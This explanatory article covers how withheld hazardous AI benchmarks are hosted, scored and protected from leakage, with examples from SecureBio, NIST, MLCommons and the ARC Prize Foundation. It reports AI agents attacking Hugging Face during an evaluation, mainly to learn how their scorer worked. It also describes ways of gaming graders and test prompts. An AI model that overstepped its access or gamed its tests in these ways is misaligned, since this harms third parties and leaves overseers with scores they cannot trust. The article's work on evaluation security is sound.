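# Hosted and query-only access to withheld hazardous test sets

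## Why are some AI test sets withheld, and what does hosting them mean?

A hosted evaluation is a test of an AI model in which the owner of the questions does not release them. A developer or researcher submits a model, or gives the owner a way to query it, and the owner runs the test and sends back a score. Machine-learning competitions have used versions of this for years, mostly to stop cheating. People who test AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone grow a pathogen or break into a computer network, are now interested in it too. Governments, companies and the public have good reason to want the results of such tests, but much less reason to want the questions and answers published online.

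### The parts of a test

Suppose a company wants to know whether language models (AI systems that read and write text) can help people bake. Its test includes this question: "A loaf made with dried yeast has not risen after three hours in a warm kitchen. Which of these could be the cause? (a) The yeast was too old. (b) The baker mixed the yeast with boiling water. (c) The baker used a glass bowl."

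That question, together with anything a model needs to attempt it, such as a photograph of the dough, is an *item*. Its *answer key* lists (a) and (b). The *score* is usually the share of items the model gets right, but someone has to decide what counts as right. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives results on several real biology tests, applies a strict rule to the multiple-choice ones. A model earns credit only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect one, so a model that answered (a) alone on the baking item would get no credit. For free-text answers, the key is a rubric, which lists what a good answer must contain and which errors make it fail.

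The *host* holds the test items, runs the test and returns the score. The *submitter* is the party whose model is tested. Outsiders have *query-only access* when they may ask for a score but may not inspect the items or the answer key.

A host can keep a test's questions secret and still be open about what the test measures. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, recommends hiding a test's content (the questions, answer key, marking rule and method of averaging) and publishing its design (the ability it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does). The College Board already does this with the SAT, the American college entrance exam. It guards the live questions closely but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

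### Contamination and information hazard

People withhold test items for two quite different reasons, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

One reason is *contamination*. Language models are trained on vast amounts of text, much of it from the web, so a published test is likely to end up in later models' training data. A model trained on the baking question may answer it from memory, and its score then overstates how well it can help a baker with a different problem. Truong and colleagues cite a well-known case in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the competitive programming site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones. The sample is small, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to luck.

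The other reason is *information hazard*, the risk of harm from true information becoming known. This is the main worry with a test on bioterrorism. Bricman (2023) observes in *Hashmarks* that publishing such a test in the usual way, with its solutions attached, would amount to publishing a compendium on the subject.

You can't always tell from a test's subject why it is withheld. *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026) introduces VirBench, a test that deals with viral sequence data. The only reason its creators give for withholding the full dataset is that the answers could leak into training data and spoil the results, and they do not cite biosecurity as a motive.

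Keeping items secret helps with both contamination and information hazards, but the two problems call for protection against different people. Contamination happens when items reach a training run, so the concern is developers seeing them. A retired baker could read the whole baking test without doing any damage. With an information hazard, the concern is anyone seeing the items, including the baker. Conversely, if a biosecurity specialist at an AI company reads a hazardous item, the chance of an attack hardly changes, but the company can no longer show that its model had no prior exposure to the item.

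After a leak, the owner of a contaminated test can write new items and publish the old ones once they are out of use. Neither step helps with hazardous material, which stays hazardous after the test is retired.

SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention organisation that builds many of the best-known biology tests for AI, has separate rules for contamination and hazard. Several contamination rules are aimed at AI companies. SecureBio forbids them to train on its tests and plants "canary strings", unique markers that make leaked items easy to find. It also keeps holdouts, tasks it shows to no outside party, and compares models' results on them with their results on the rest. Another rule concerns hazard and applies to every reader. SecureBio cuts from its public reports any material it judges too dangerous to print, based on its own list of high-risk topics or on consultation with academics, civil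 society and governments.

### Where the hazard lies

Bricman sees danger in a hazardous test set's answers and in the collection as a whole, since questions paired with correct answers amount to a public "FAQ" on the topic. He proposes publishing the questions and scrambling the answers cryptographically, which works only if the questions are safe to read.

Some test sets are withheld even though they contain no dangerous answers. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) presents a SecureBio test of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests. For 398 of its 542 prompts, the right response from a model serving the general public is a refusal, so the answer key contains nothing dangerous. SecureBio still restricts access to the prompts. The paper even withholds the name of one topic, which it calls "anonymized for safety". That topic made up 42–45% of the dangerous prompts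 that the four most cautious models wrongly answered, and most of the 52 models in the study answered every prompt in it. The paper does not explain why it withholds the name, but presumably a reader who knew the topic would know what to ask a chatbot. Even a topic's name can therefore be hazardous when it is published with the finding that models' safeguards fail there.

Scoring rubrics can be hazardous too, and this risk usually gets too little attention. In one SecureBio task, an AI agent has to alter a DNA sequence so that it gets past the software companies use to screen for dangerous orders. Reflection AI found that scores on this task depended heavily on whether a model chose a strategy that could earn credit under the rubric. Such a rubric is in effect a list of approaches that specialists think are worth trying.

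A test set can also be more hazardous than any of its individual prompts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, a notice from an industry body that funds AI safety research, describes a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, built on a framework that follows the steps in a biological attack. A reader might learn nothing from any one prompt, but the full set, in order, might serve as an outline of the whole attack. When the Forum wrote, the dataset's release was awaiting an information hazard review.

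### From full publication to results only

Between printing everything and printing nothing, test owners have settled on a few arrangements.

Full publication is the most open approach. Stanford publishes the prompts, scoring and model outputs for HELM, its broad test suite for language models, so anyone can rerun it, dispute an answer or notice a flawed question. But full publication does not protect a test against contamination, and nobody could responsibly run a hazardous test this way.

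The next option is release on request, in which the owner sends the items, usually with the answer key, to people it has vetted. The leading example in biosecurity is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures how well a model can help work out why a virology experiment failed in the laboratory. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio removed any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, of which 221 include an image.

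SecureBio also left out of the VCT a small portion of virology that it "judged excessively hazardous", and its April 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 again describes the test as excluding overtly hazardous material. The remaining questions cover methods that laboratories use every day for beneficial work, though many of these methods could also serve someone with bad intentions. Excluding the worst material makes release on request easier to defend, because the harm from a leak would be real but limited.

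The Frontier Model Forum, which supported the test's development through its AI Safety Fund, says the test is available to safety teams, regulatory bodies and academic researchers working on AI and biological safety. Vetting probably varies in strictness. One example is a request form from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety for a different dataset, made up of papers for testing methods that remove hazardous knowledge from models. Applicants must give their affiliations and the names of all collaborators, and agree not to share the data beyond that group without permission. They are told to email if they have heard nothing within 24 hours, so the check is quick, and it relies largely on their word.

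*2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio licenses its evaluations to several leading AI developers. Reflection AI, for example, ran SecureBio's tests itself to assess its Beam model, including the text-only part of a revised VCT that dates from July 2026 and has 279 questions. For another test, World-Class Biology, it had three language models mark the answers against SecureBio's own reference explanations and rubrics, so it held both the questions and the means of marking them. It also ran all 100 questions of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which focuses on pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use as weapons. Mueller and Donoughe class that test as non-public, a label that evidently still allows developers to see the questions.

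Releasing a test set on request mainly defends against information hazard, by keeping the material away from the general public. Its protections against contamination are a contract and a holdout set. Marshall and colleagues accept requests for their BioTIER prompts for legitimate model evaluation. They acknowledge that access could lead developers to train with the test in mind, and they keep back a set of prompts to detect this.

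In a hosted evaluation, the items stay with the host. SecureBio also hosted the VCT when it tested two unreleased versions of GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026. One company can therefore receive a test as a file while another receives only its score on the same test. When SecureBio runs tests for developers, it does not give them the solutions, and it reports only overall statistics so that they cannot work on particular tasks.

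In the most closed arrangement, outsiders see only results. A developer writes its own questions, tests its own model and publishes the score, and nobody else can submit a model. Readers depend entirely on what the developer chooses to report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked several such reports against STREAM, a list of what a report on a chemical or biological test should disclose. OpenAI's report on its o3 model met, at least in part, 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, which derives from a public set of questions about laboratory protocols. For the company's in-house Long-form Biorisk Questions, it met 8 of 22. Readers therefore got less explanation for the test they had no other way to examine, though one pair of tests cannot establish a pattern.

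### Where the idea of hosting came from

Hosting predates concerns about language models and bioweapons. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long tested commercial face recognition software on images that the vendors never see. Truong and colleagues describe its 2006 trial, which tested every vendor's software on the same withheld data in the same environment so that no vendor could tune its product to the test. NIST often keeps the data secret after a trial ends.

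Kaggle, the commercial platform for data science contests, made a weaker form of secrecy familiar to many programmers. Contestants get feedback on their entries during the contest, but the final ranking depends on a hidden test set. Kaggle traditionally hides only the answers to that set. Contestants download the questions, run their programs on their own computers and upload their answers for marking. This is adequate for a task like predicting house prices, but it would not protect a test whose questions are themselves dangerous.

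*Evaluation-as-a-Service* (Hanbury, Müller et al., 2018), a white paper first released in 2015, calls Kaggle's approach, then the industry standard, "data-to-algorithms". The alternative, "algorithms-to-data", keeps the data on a central system and brings the programs there. The paper gives three reasons why an owner might be unable to distribute data. The data may be too big to send. They may change so fast that a frozen copy is of little interest, as with live news recommendations. Or the owner may have no right to share them, because of patients' privacy, a company's commercial secrets or a website's terms of service. Twitter's terms, for instance, forbade redistributing tweets, so from 2013 the organisers of one search contest kept the collection themselves and let participants reach it only through a programming interface.

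The closest precursor to today's hosted tests is probably VISCERAL, a European project on medical scans that the white paper also describes. Each team received a virtual machine, a self-contained computer in the cloud, where it installed its software and had some training scans to practise on. When the test began, the organisers locked the teams out, took over the machines and connected them to a separate store of test scans, so the software could process the scans without the teams seeing them.

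The white paper doesn't list information hazard among its reasons, but medical privacy is similar because in both cases the harm comes from a person reading the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) proposes holding the most dangerous biological training data in "trusted research environments" modelled on those for health records. Approved users would run their code inside these environments, and only checked outputs would leave.

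The VISCERAL arrangement depended on teams giving up control of their software, which developers of leading commercial language models seldom do. They keep the model on their own servers and let the host query it from outside. Truong and colleagues point out that every query contains the complete test question, which the provider may log. Unless the developer agrees to additional safeguards, a hosted test of such a model can keep its questions secret from everyone except the company being tested.

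## How does a hosted test run, and who sees the questions?

A model has to receive a question to answer it, so whoever controls the computer running the model can read the question. Most practical differences between hosted tests depend on who controls that computer. Sometimes the host runs the model on its own machines. More often, with commercial models, the developer runs the model and the host sends it questions from outside. Occasionally the host's staff work on the developer's systems.

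### Running the model on the host's machines

The submitter gives the host either the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves) or a complete program that produces answers. The host loads the submission onto a machine that holds the hidden questions, runs it, marks the answers against the key and reports a score. If the machine has no network connection, the submitter learns only what the host chooses to send back.

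NIST, the US standards agency behind the face recognition trials, opened a general service of roughly this kind in summer 2026. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) sets out a plan in which some organisations supply a dataset that nobody else can access, others supply models, and the agency brings the two together as a neutral third party. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page, the agency will protect both data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a government label for material that is not secret but that officials may not circulate freely. This suggests NIST expects to hold at least some of the models itself.

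NIST's *Human Genome Variant Curation* (2026), the specification for one of the opening tests, gives a harmless example of the routine. The model receives an image of DNA sequencing data from a small region of the genome and a text list of variants reportedly found there. It has to decide whether the whole list is correct. NIST repeats this for 10,000 images, compares the answers with expert-confirmed labels, and averages two error rates: how often the model approves a list containing a mistake, and how often it rejects a correct list. Lower scores are better, and always giving the same answer would score 0.5. The single example model in NIST's *AITE Test Results* scored 0.56. An outsider can therefore learn the test's format, size, source and scoring rule, and see that this model failed, without seeing any of the images.

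The other two opening tests, described in NIST's *AITE Overview*, use 641 trials on quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons) and 3,000 trials on public safety imagery. None of the three tasks is hazardous. NIST wants the service to handle data "where public distribution is undesired", and its road map includes security good enough for controlled government data, so the service could conceivably host a hazardous set later. But the programme launched with results from only one model, which is too little to tell whether leading developers will hand over their models.

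The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, has more experience running other people's code. Its ARC-AGI tests are puzzles, and in the first two versions the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. When an outside team claims an exceptional score, the foundation may choose to check it using the procedure in its *Official Testing Policy*. The team packages its whole solution, which must be open source, as a Kaggle notebook that runs in under 12 hours without anyone adjusting it. Foundation staff read the code to make sure it does not log sensitive information or contact unknown services. Then they open the notebook, swap the public puzzles for hidden ones and run it.

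Some hidden puzzles still end up on other companies' computers. Kaggle's own computing power is limited, so the foundation expects most competitive entries to use computers rented from an outside company, and it allows entries to call commercial AI models. Staff open the accounts and use their own credentials, and they rarely accept an entry that would send data to a service they do not trust. The code audit can show what the submitted program does with the data, but not what the outside companies do with it. That may be tolerable for grid puzzles, but the host of a hazardous set would want to cut the network connection altogether, which would restrict the test to programs that run on the host's own hardware.

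### Querying the developer's model from outside

The host can test most leading commercial models only through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The host's software sends the model one test item at a time and stores each answer. The host marks the answers itself, so it never has to share the answer key.

A hazardous test usually requires the developer to do more than open an account. For SecureBio's April 2026 test of GPT-5.5, OpenAI switched off the API filters that block dangerous biological questions. Without such help, the results can be close to meaningless, because the host would struggle to tell whether a low score reflects refusals or a lack of knowledge. SecureBio found that GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, refused 35% of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and that Anthropic's Opus 4 refused more than 90%.

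Developers also train models to refuse, which adds to the difficulty created by filters. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of the next model, for which the host also had a "railfree" version with neither the filters nor the trained refusals. On a task about getting DNA sequences past the screening of commercial orders, the version meant for launch refused outright, while the railfree version set a new record. SecureBio tested the safeguards separately once the model was in limited release. With them in place, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts in BioTIER and responded correctly to 99% of the safe ones. A single hosted assessment may therefore need several versions of one model, which only the developer can supply. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, likewise received both the final and railfree versions of GPT-5.6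 Sol through an API, along with access to the model's raw written reasoning.

This cooperation means the developer knows exactly when the test is happening. If a stranger sends the question about the loaf that would not rise to a public chatbot, it disappears among millions of others. But if a known testing organisation sends it to a special version of the model that is open for eight days, anyone who reads the log can tell that it is a test item. Repeating the test also leaves more entries in the log. SecureBio runs its question-and-answer tests at least ten times per model to get a stable average, so a single assessment on the VCT's 322 questions means more than 3,000 queries.

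The log also contains the model's answers, many of them correct. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, so a company that kept the transcripts would have correct answers to roughly two-thirds of the questions, although it would not know which ones. Withholding the answer key therefore protects less as models improve, and the transcripts of a hazardous test need to be guarded about as carefully as the key.

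Having an outside host query the model conceals little when developers already have the questions, as with the VCT. It still means readers do not have to trust a developer's account of its own score.

### Working inside the developer

When a model is not available on any API, or the host wants to see more than an API returns, the host's staff can bring the items to the developer, load them onto the developer's systems and run the test there, using the weights without taking a copy. They may also be able to see the model's internal reasoning or the logs of earlier training.

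Running the test on the developer's site lets the host examine the model most closely but gives it the least control over its questions, because the developer administers the machines. The host's staff can protect the answer key by marking the model's outputs elsewhere. If they mark on site, the key is exposed as well.

Few accounts of hazardous test sets run this way have been published. The nearest recent case is an inquiry into a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools) attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, while they were supposed to be completing a security evaluation. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that OpenAI gave investigators about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and arranged for them to talk with its staff. Outsiders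 rarely get such material. But the investigators relied on data OpenAI supplied, and their agreement with OpenAI ruled out some questions, including how well its safeguards had worked.

The table sets out who is in a position to read each part of a test. Whether anyone does read it is another matter.

| Arrangement | Items | Answer key | Weights | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host runs submitted weights or code | Host, plus any outside service the code contacts | Host | Submitter and host; host may get only code that calls a model elsewhere | Host, plus any outside service the code contacts |
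| Host queries the developer's API | Host and developer | Host | Developer | Host and developer |
| Host's staff test inside the developer | Host and developer | Host, if marking happens elsewhere; otherwise both | Developer; host's staff can use them but not take them away | Host and developer |

### Matching secrecy to exposure

A host can treat some test items differently from others. MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium that sets standards for measuring AI, divides its AILuminate test into four levels. The test measures how often a chatbot responds unacceptably to prompts in 12 categories, from defamation to weapons of mass destruction. MLCommons' *Technical Users* page lists the levels as follows.

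| Level | Prompts | Who may have the prompts | Grader | Where it runs | May the submitter publish the result as an MLCommons score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 | Anyone | Open source | Submitter's machines | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | Licensed users | Open source | Submitter's machines | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | Licensed users | Private | MLCommons' service | No |
| Official | 12,000 | MLCommons only | Private | MLCommons' service | Yes |

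A company can tune its chatbot in-house with a free grader, try it against the real grader, and then ask MLCommons to run the official test. For the official test, the chatbot must be reachable online, and a cloud service sends it one prompt at a time. MLCommons' software passes each prompt and response to the grader, records the verdict in a journal of the run, and turns the journal into a report.

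The web page describes the 1,200 public prompts as a 10% sample of the official test, but *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper on the first version, says they come from the practice set. The paper's account is more plausible, because otherwise MLCommons would have published a tenth of the prompts it calls confidential.

Keeping the grader private guards against a different kind of cheating than keeping the prompts private. The grader is a group of AI models that jointly judge each response, and MLCommons keeps secret which models it uses and how it combines their verdicts. A company with a copy of the grader could use it to filter its chatbot's output, blocking exactly the responses the grader would fail. The chatbot would then get a perfect score but might still be unsafe in ways the grader misses.

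Ghosh and colleagues say the official AILuminate prompts are kept secret to resist overfitting, in which a system does well on familiar prompts and worse on new ones. The prompts cover dangerous subjects, but a prompt asking how to make a bomb contains no instructions for making one. Memorising even a few prompts could affect a system's grade, because the top grade allows no more than 0.1% of responses to break the rules, which is 12 responses on 12,000 prompts.

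The ARC Prize Foundation sorts its hidden items by who has already handled them. It uses a "semi-private" set to test commercial models through their APIs and a "private" set for the final ranking in its Kaggle competition. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, give 120 puzzles to each set in the second version of the test, ARC-AGI-2. They describe the private set as theoretically free from leakage, whereas the semi-private one carries some risk because commercial APIs have received it. In 2025 the competition drew 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, and the best scored 24% on the private set. (Thousands of scores can themselves give away something about hidden answers, a problem for a later section.)

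Testing a model with public weights can also expose the semi-private puzzles, even though the foundation could in principle run the model in isolation. If the model's creator offers no API, the foundation uses another company that does, and that company receives the puzzles.

### What the usual protections can prove

The foundation tests a commercial model only if its provider agrees to *zero data retention*, a promise not to store the prompts sent to it. The promise mainly guards against accidents, since a hidden test item in a stored log could end up in a future training set. But a host outside the company cannot verify that the prompts are deleted, and the foundation concedes that limited leakage is possible over time. Secure enclaves, which encrypt the computation so that the machine's operator cannot read it, are meant to replace the promise with something the host can check.

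Unlike grid puzzles, questions about dangerous pathogens are what a provider's misuse monitoring is designed to catch, and the provider may want to keep flagged prompts for review. A host should find out whether the provider's promise not to keep prompts also covers flagged ones.

Contracts can cover more than storage. Besides banning training on the test, as SecureBio does, a host can set rules for how companies prepare. MLCommons discourages anything that raises a score without making the system correspondingly safer, such as studying the test's topics and tuning the chatbot to refuse only those. It also requires the system a company advertises to be the one MLCommons tested, with the same instructions and safety features. Even an accidental violation can lead to a permanent ban. MLCommons checks compliance partly by technical means and partly by asking developers for periodic declarations.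 Such rules give companies a reason to comply, but a host can act only on the violations it learns about.

SecureBio reserves the right to decline a test if the protections are inadequate, and says its procedures protect against harmful misuse even if a company breaks its contract. It doesn't explain why, but part of the reason is presumably that a biology company or AI laboratory that has a log of difficult questions but not SecureBio's solutions is not much closer to causing an outbreak. If so, the main harm from a broken contract is an untrustworthy score. But a log is still an extra copy of sensitive material that someone could steal.

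Hosts can also limit what a model does with a question while answering it. The ARC Prize Foundation gives models no web search, because a model that searches for help may put the hidden puzzle into its search terms. A host that runs submitted code can disconnect the machine from the internet for the same reason. But some hazardous tests make little sense under these restrictions. SecureBio's ABLE measures whether an agent can carry out a protein design project with specialised biological software, and the agent has web search for all nine tasks. Removing web search would protect the wording of the tasks, but the test would no longer resemble the work it is meant to represent.

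An agent with tools can also cause trouble on its own. METR (2026) and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Greenblatt reports that the agents' most common reason for joining it was to learn how their test's scorer worked. A host is therefore wise to keep the answer key and grader on a different machine from the agent's.

Canary strings help the host detect a leak after it has happened, by searching the web for the strings or testing whether a model can reproduce them. A match is strong evidence that the file has leaked, but the absence of one means little because anyone copying the questions can delete the string. A string at the top of the file also won't reach the developer if the host sends only the text of each question.

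Other hosts assume that items will leak and plan to replace them. The ARC Prize Foundation releases a new version of its test about once a year. MLCommons commissioned reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set while checking for systems that do worse on them. Replacement is the most dependable of these protections for measurement, because it doesn't require anyone to keep a promise. But it is expensive for a test that specialists have to write, like the VCT, and it doesn't make the old questions any less hazardous.

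### Comparing scores to find a leak

A model that has seen part of a test before should do unusually well on that part. Hosts check for this by comparing scores on more exposed items with scores on less exposed ones.

Before accepting an outside team's result, the ARC Prize Foundation checks that the scores on public and semi-private puzzles differ by no more than 10 percentage points for ARC-AGI-1, 3 for ARC-AGI-2 and 15 for ARC-AGI-3. The check is designed to reject programs that have memorised the public puzzles. The limits vary because the public puzzles are easier than the semi-private ones in ARC-AGI-1, about equally hard in ARC-AGI-2 and harder in ARC-AGI-3.

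The 3-point range is a rough check. Each of the 120 puzzles is worth about 0.8 points, so the range allows a difference of fewer than four puzzles. If the puzzles behave like independent draws, a program that can solve half of all such puzzles has a standard error of about 4.6 points on a set that size. An honest entry could easily fall outside the range by chance, and a program that had seen both sets would pass comfortably.

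The foundation checks for leaks of the semi-private set by tracking the gap between the public and semi-private scores over the years. Models could have trained on the public puzzles, so if the semi-private score starts to catch up, the hidden puzzles may have leaked too. But the gap will also close if models become good at both sets, so a narrowing gap is only a reason to investigate.

Comparison also misses a kind of overfitting that can happen without a leak. Chollet and colleagues noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model, referred to numbers in a puzzle by the colours ARC assigns to them, such as green for 3 and magenta for 6, although their prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model's training data evidently included a good deal of ARC material. This doesn't show that it included a hidden puzzle, because the public ones use the same colours. Chollet and colleagues worry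 that when the public and hidden puzzles are very similar, a model trained heavily on the public ones gains an advantage on the hidden ones too. They think this is happening with the first two versions of ARC, but cannot say how much it helps or whether any developer intended it.

AILuminate is open to the same problem. MLCommons drew its practice and official prompts at random from one pool, so practice scores predict official ones well, but a company can also prepare thoroughly for the official prompts without seeing them. This preparation is useful if it makes the chatbot refuse dangerous requests in general. If the chatbot instead learns to recognise the style of MLCommons' prompts, its official score will be misleading, and comparing it with the practice score would not reveal the problem.

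The owner of a hazardous test generally has no public version to compare against, so SecureBio uses its holdouts instead. If a model does much better on the ordinary items than on the holdout, the ordinary items have probably leaked to its developer. With a small holdout, the difference stands out only if the model gained a good deal from leaked items, because a score around 60% on 50 questions has a standard error of about 7 points.

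Using a holdout also makes it less useful for later tests. SecureBio regularly checks models against its holdouts, and if a model runs on its developer's servers, the check sends the questions there. The holdout is then no longer hidden from that developer, whatever the contract forbids. The host can limit the exposure by spacing out the checks or sending only part of the holdout each time. To keep the questions entirely unexposed, it has to use them only on models it can run on its own machines.

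## Who runs the host, and who is allowed to submit?

SecureBio runs the best-documented hosted tests of dangerous biological abilities. Its public dashboard gives scores for models from nine companies on more than a dozen measures, going back more than three years.

Governments test models too. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has publicised its Canadian counterpart's advice that evaluators explain a test's purpose and method clearly but withhold sensitive details, such as datasets on cyberattacks or on chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. Withholding them is meant to prevent misuse and avoid contamination.

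NIST is much more open to participants, but its test material is less hazardous. Anyone who accepts its rules and signs a participation agreement may take part, although NIST plans to admit only a very limited number of outside models in the first of four phases. Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services, made a similar offer in *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI*, promising that AI builders of any size could test with it. (The USAISI was the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) Truong and colleagues describe Scale's private leaderboards as ranking models in fields like coding and mathematics.

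SecureBio's published rules describe engagements with particular firms and contain no general offer to score submitted models. A university group that built its own virology model could apply to take NIST's genomics test by signing an agreement, but it would have to persuade SecureBio to score the model on SecureBio's pathogen questions.

### Government, nonprofit, consortium, company or developer

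| Host | Examples | Who pays | Where the expertise comes from | What could end the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government body | NIST, UK AISI | Taxpayers | Staff, other agencies, contractors | A new government or a smaller budget |
| Nonprofit | SecureBio, ARC Prize Foundation | Donors, sometimes developers | Specialist staff and recruited experts | Donors leave, or developers stop cooperating |
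| Industry consortium | MLCommons | Member organisations | Members' staff and contractors | Members withdraw |
| Company | Scale AI | Customers and investors | Hired experts | A sale or a change of business |
| Developer | OpenAI, for its in-house questions | The developer | Its own researchers | The developer changes or drops the test |

A government body has the best legal position. It can classify its questions and vet the people who handle them, while the other hosts in the table have to rely mainly on contracts and physical security. It also doesn't need developers' money. Truong and colleagues rate trust in NIST as high because it is neutral and has government backing, and trust in Scale as only moderate. UK AISI says that independent evaluators in general can choose which risks to look for. A developer might prefer not to look for some of those risks.

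But a government can have favourites, especially when its own country's companies are competing with foreign ones, so a foreign developer has good reason to hesitate before giving it a model with the safeguards off. The power to classify questions also doesn't give a government any power over models. UK AISI evidently got no extra time with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for being part of the state. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, each had less than a week with the model.

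Governments may also lack the staff and infrastructure. Scale argues that without outside testers, governments would have to build costly testing systems that could not keep up with demand. Scale sells outside testing, which is a reason to discount its argument somewhat, but the US institute did sign the agreement.

A nonprofit can specialise and can publish what it finds. SecureBio publishes corrections and, where it thinks disclosure is appropriate, prints its own report or statement beside the company's so that nobody can quote its findings out of context. A nonprofit's weak point is funding. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support for such work unpredictable and insufficient. The obvious other source of money is the companies whose models are being tested.

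A consortium has steadier income, and its members have a reason to watch each other. If MLCommons graded one company's chatbot too leniently, rival companies would complain, but they would have less reason to complain about a test that was easy on all of them. A hazardous test would also be awkward for a large membership body to run, because the body would have to keep the questions from most of its paying members.

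A commercial host can hire experts quickly and handle many customers, but Truong and colleagues worry about firms that create a test, run it and also sell access or consulting, because such a firm may shape the test to suit its clients. Scale's offer also let builders choose whether to share their results with the US institute, so a company could keep an alarming score private.

A developer that tests its own model doesn't have to send the questions anywhere, and its engineers know best how to get the model to perform well. They can also test it repeatedly during training, while there is still time to make changes. But outsiders have to take the results on trust. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, accepts that this is a problem. According to its report *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, outside assessments can confirm a company's claims, add independence of method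 and fill gaps in expertise. The report recommends them "where appropriate", which leaves companies a lot of discretion over when to use them.

A government body is probably the best host for the most dangerous questions, because no other host can protect them under secrecy law. The host does not have to write the questions itself. NIST's service already lets one organisation supply a dataset while NIST holds it and runs the test, and a specialist group could write a biological test under the same arrangement.

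### Rules against conflicts of interest

SecureBio, a nonprofit, asks developers to cover its costs for some assessments and accepts no money for others. Its public reports disclose which arrangement applied. It never takes money that depends on the result, and it does not let developers control its work, including its methods and conclusions.

The company sees the report before publication and may point out confidential business information for removal, but it has no authority to remove unfavorable results. If SecureBio does cut something, it says whether the cut affects the conclusions. This disclosure is especially useful for a hazardous test, because anyone could cite secrecy to justify dropping an awkward finding, and readers cannot check the missing passage themselves.

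SecureBio's rules build on AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for outside evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of testing organisations. Transluce, the nonprofit that founded and chairs the network, dates the standard to December 2025 on its *Governance* page. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists SecureBio, METR and the research institute RAND among the network's other founding members, and says the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard. AEF-1 asks for enough technical access for evaluators to test what they intend to. The company being tested may not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest.

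Evaluators wrote the AEF-1 standard for themselves, so outside criticism of it is useful. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds many loopholes in it. AEF-1's checklist asks whether any evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time. Someone who left the developer last month, or who is waiting for a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

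Bak-Coleman's best example is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the checklist still accurately recorded no simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks in the disclosure section of its own report, which is the source for this example, perhaps because of AEF-1's general duty to disclose. The example therefore shows a bad checklist question more clearly than concealment. But the evaluator stayed on the assessment, and disclosure does not remove an incentive to please a prospective employer.

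Another gap in AEF-1 is that it bars control by the company under test but does not explicitly bar control by its rivals. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, as one of its embedded assessors (outside evaluators who work within the developer). Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that if Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the arrangement on that ground. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. With a hidden test, though, a rival with influence over the host could bias the verdict and might also see the questions.

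The ARC Prize Foundation has a tighter rule. Its board members and staff must disclose shares, advisory roles and "previous or pending employment" at any lab whose models it tests, and anyone with such an interest stays out of decisions about testing that lab or publishing its results. The foundation accepts donations and free computing credits from AI labs, but it names its donors and gives them no access to hidden puzzles. Sponsors also can't delay a bad score, because the foundation publishes within 30 days of a model's public release, or of the end of testing if the model is already out. A panel of outside academics reviews its methods and policy, but not each result. A host of hazardous test sets could copy nearly all of this, provided it found panel members it could trust with the questions.

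None of these rules deals with the company's power to choose a different host next time. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select, and proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. This is overstated, because government institutes also assess AI safety, but they too depend largely on the developer's cooperation. Tech Policy Press proposes that leading companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum getting it started. This would make a host less dependent on any one customer, though the money would still come from the industry.

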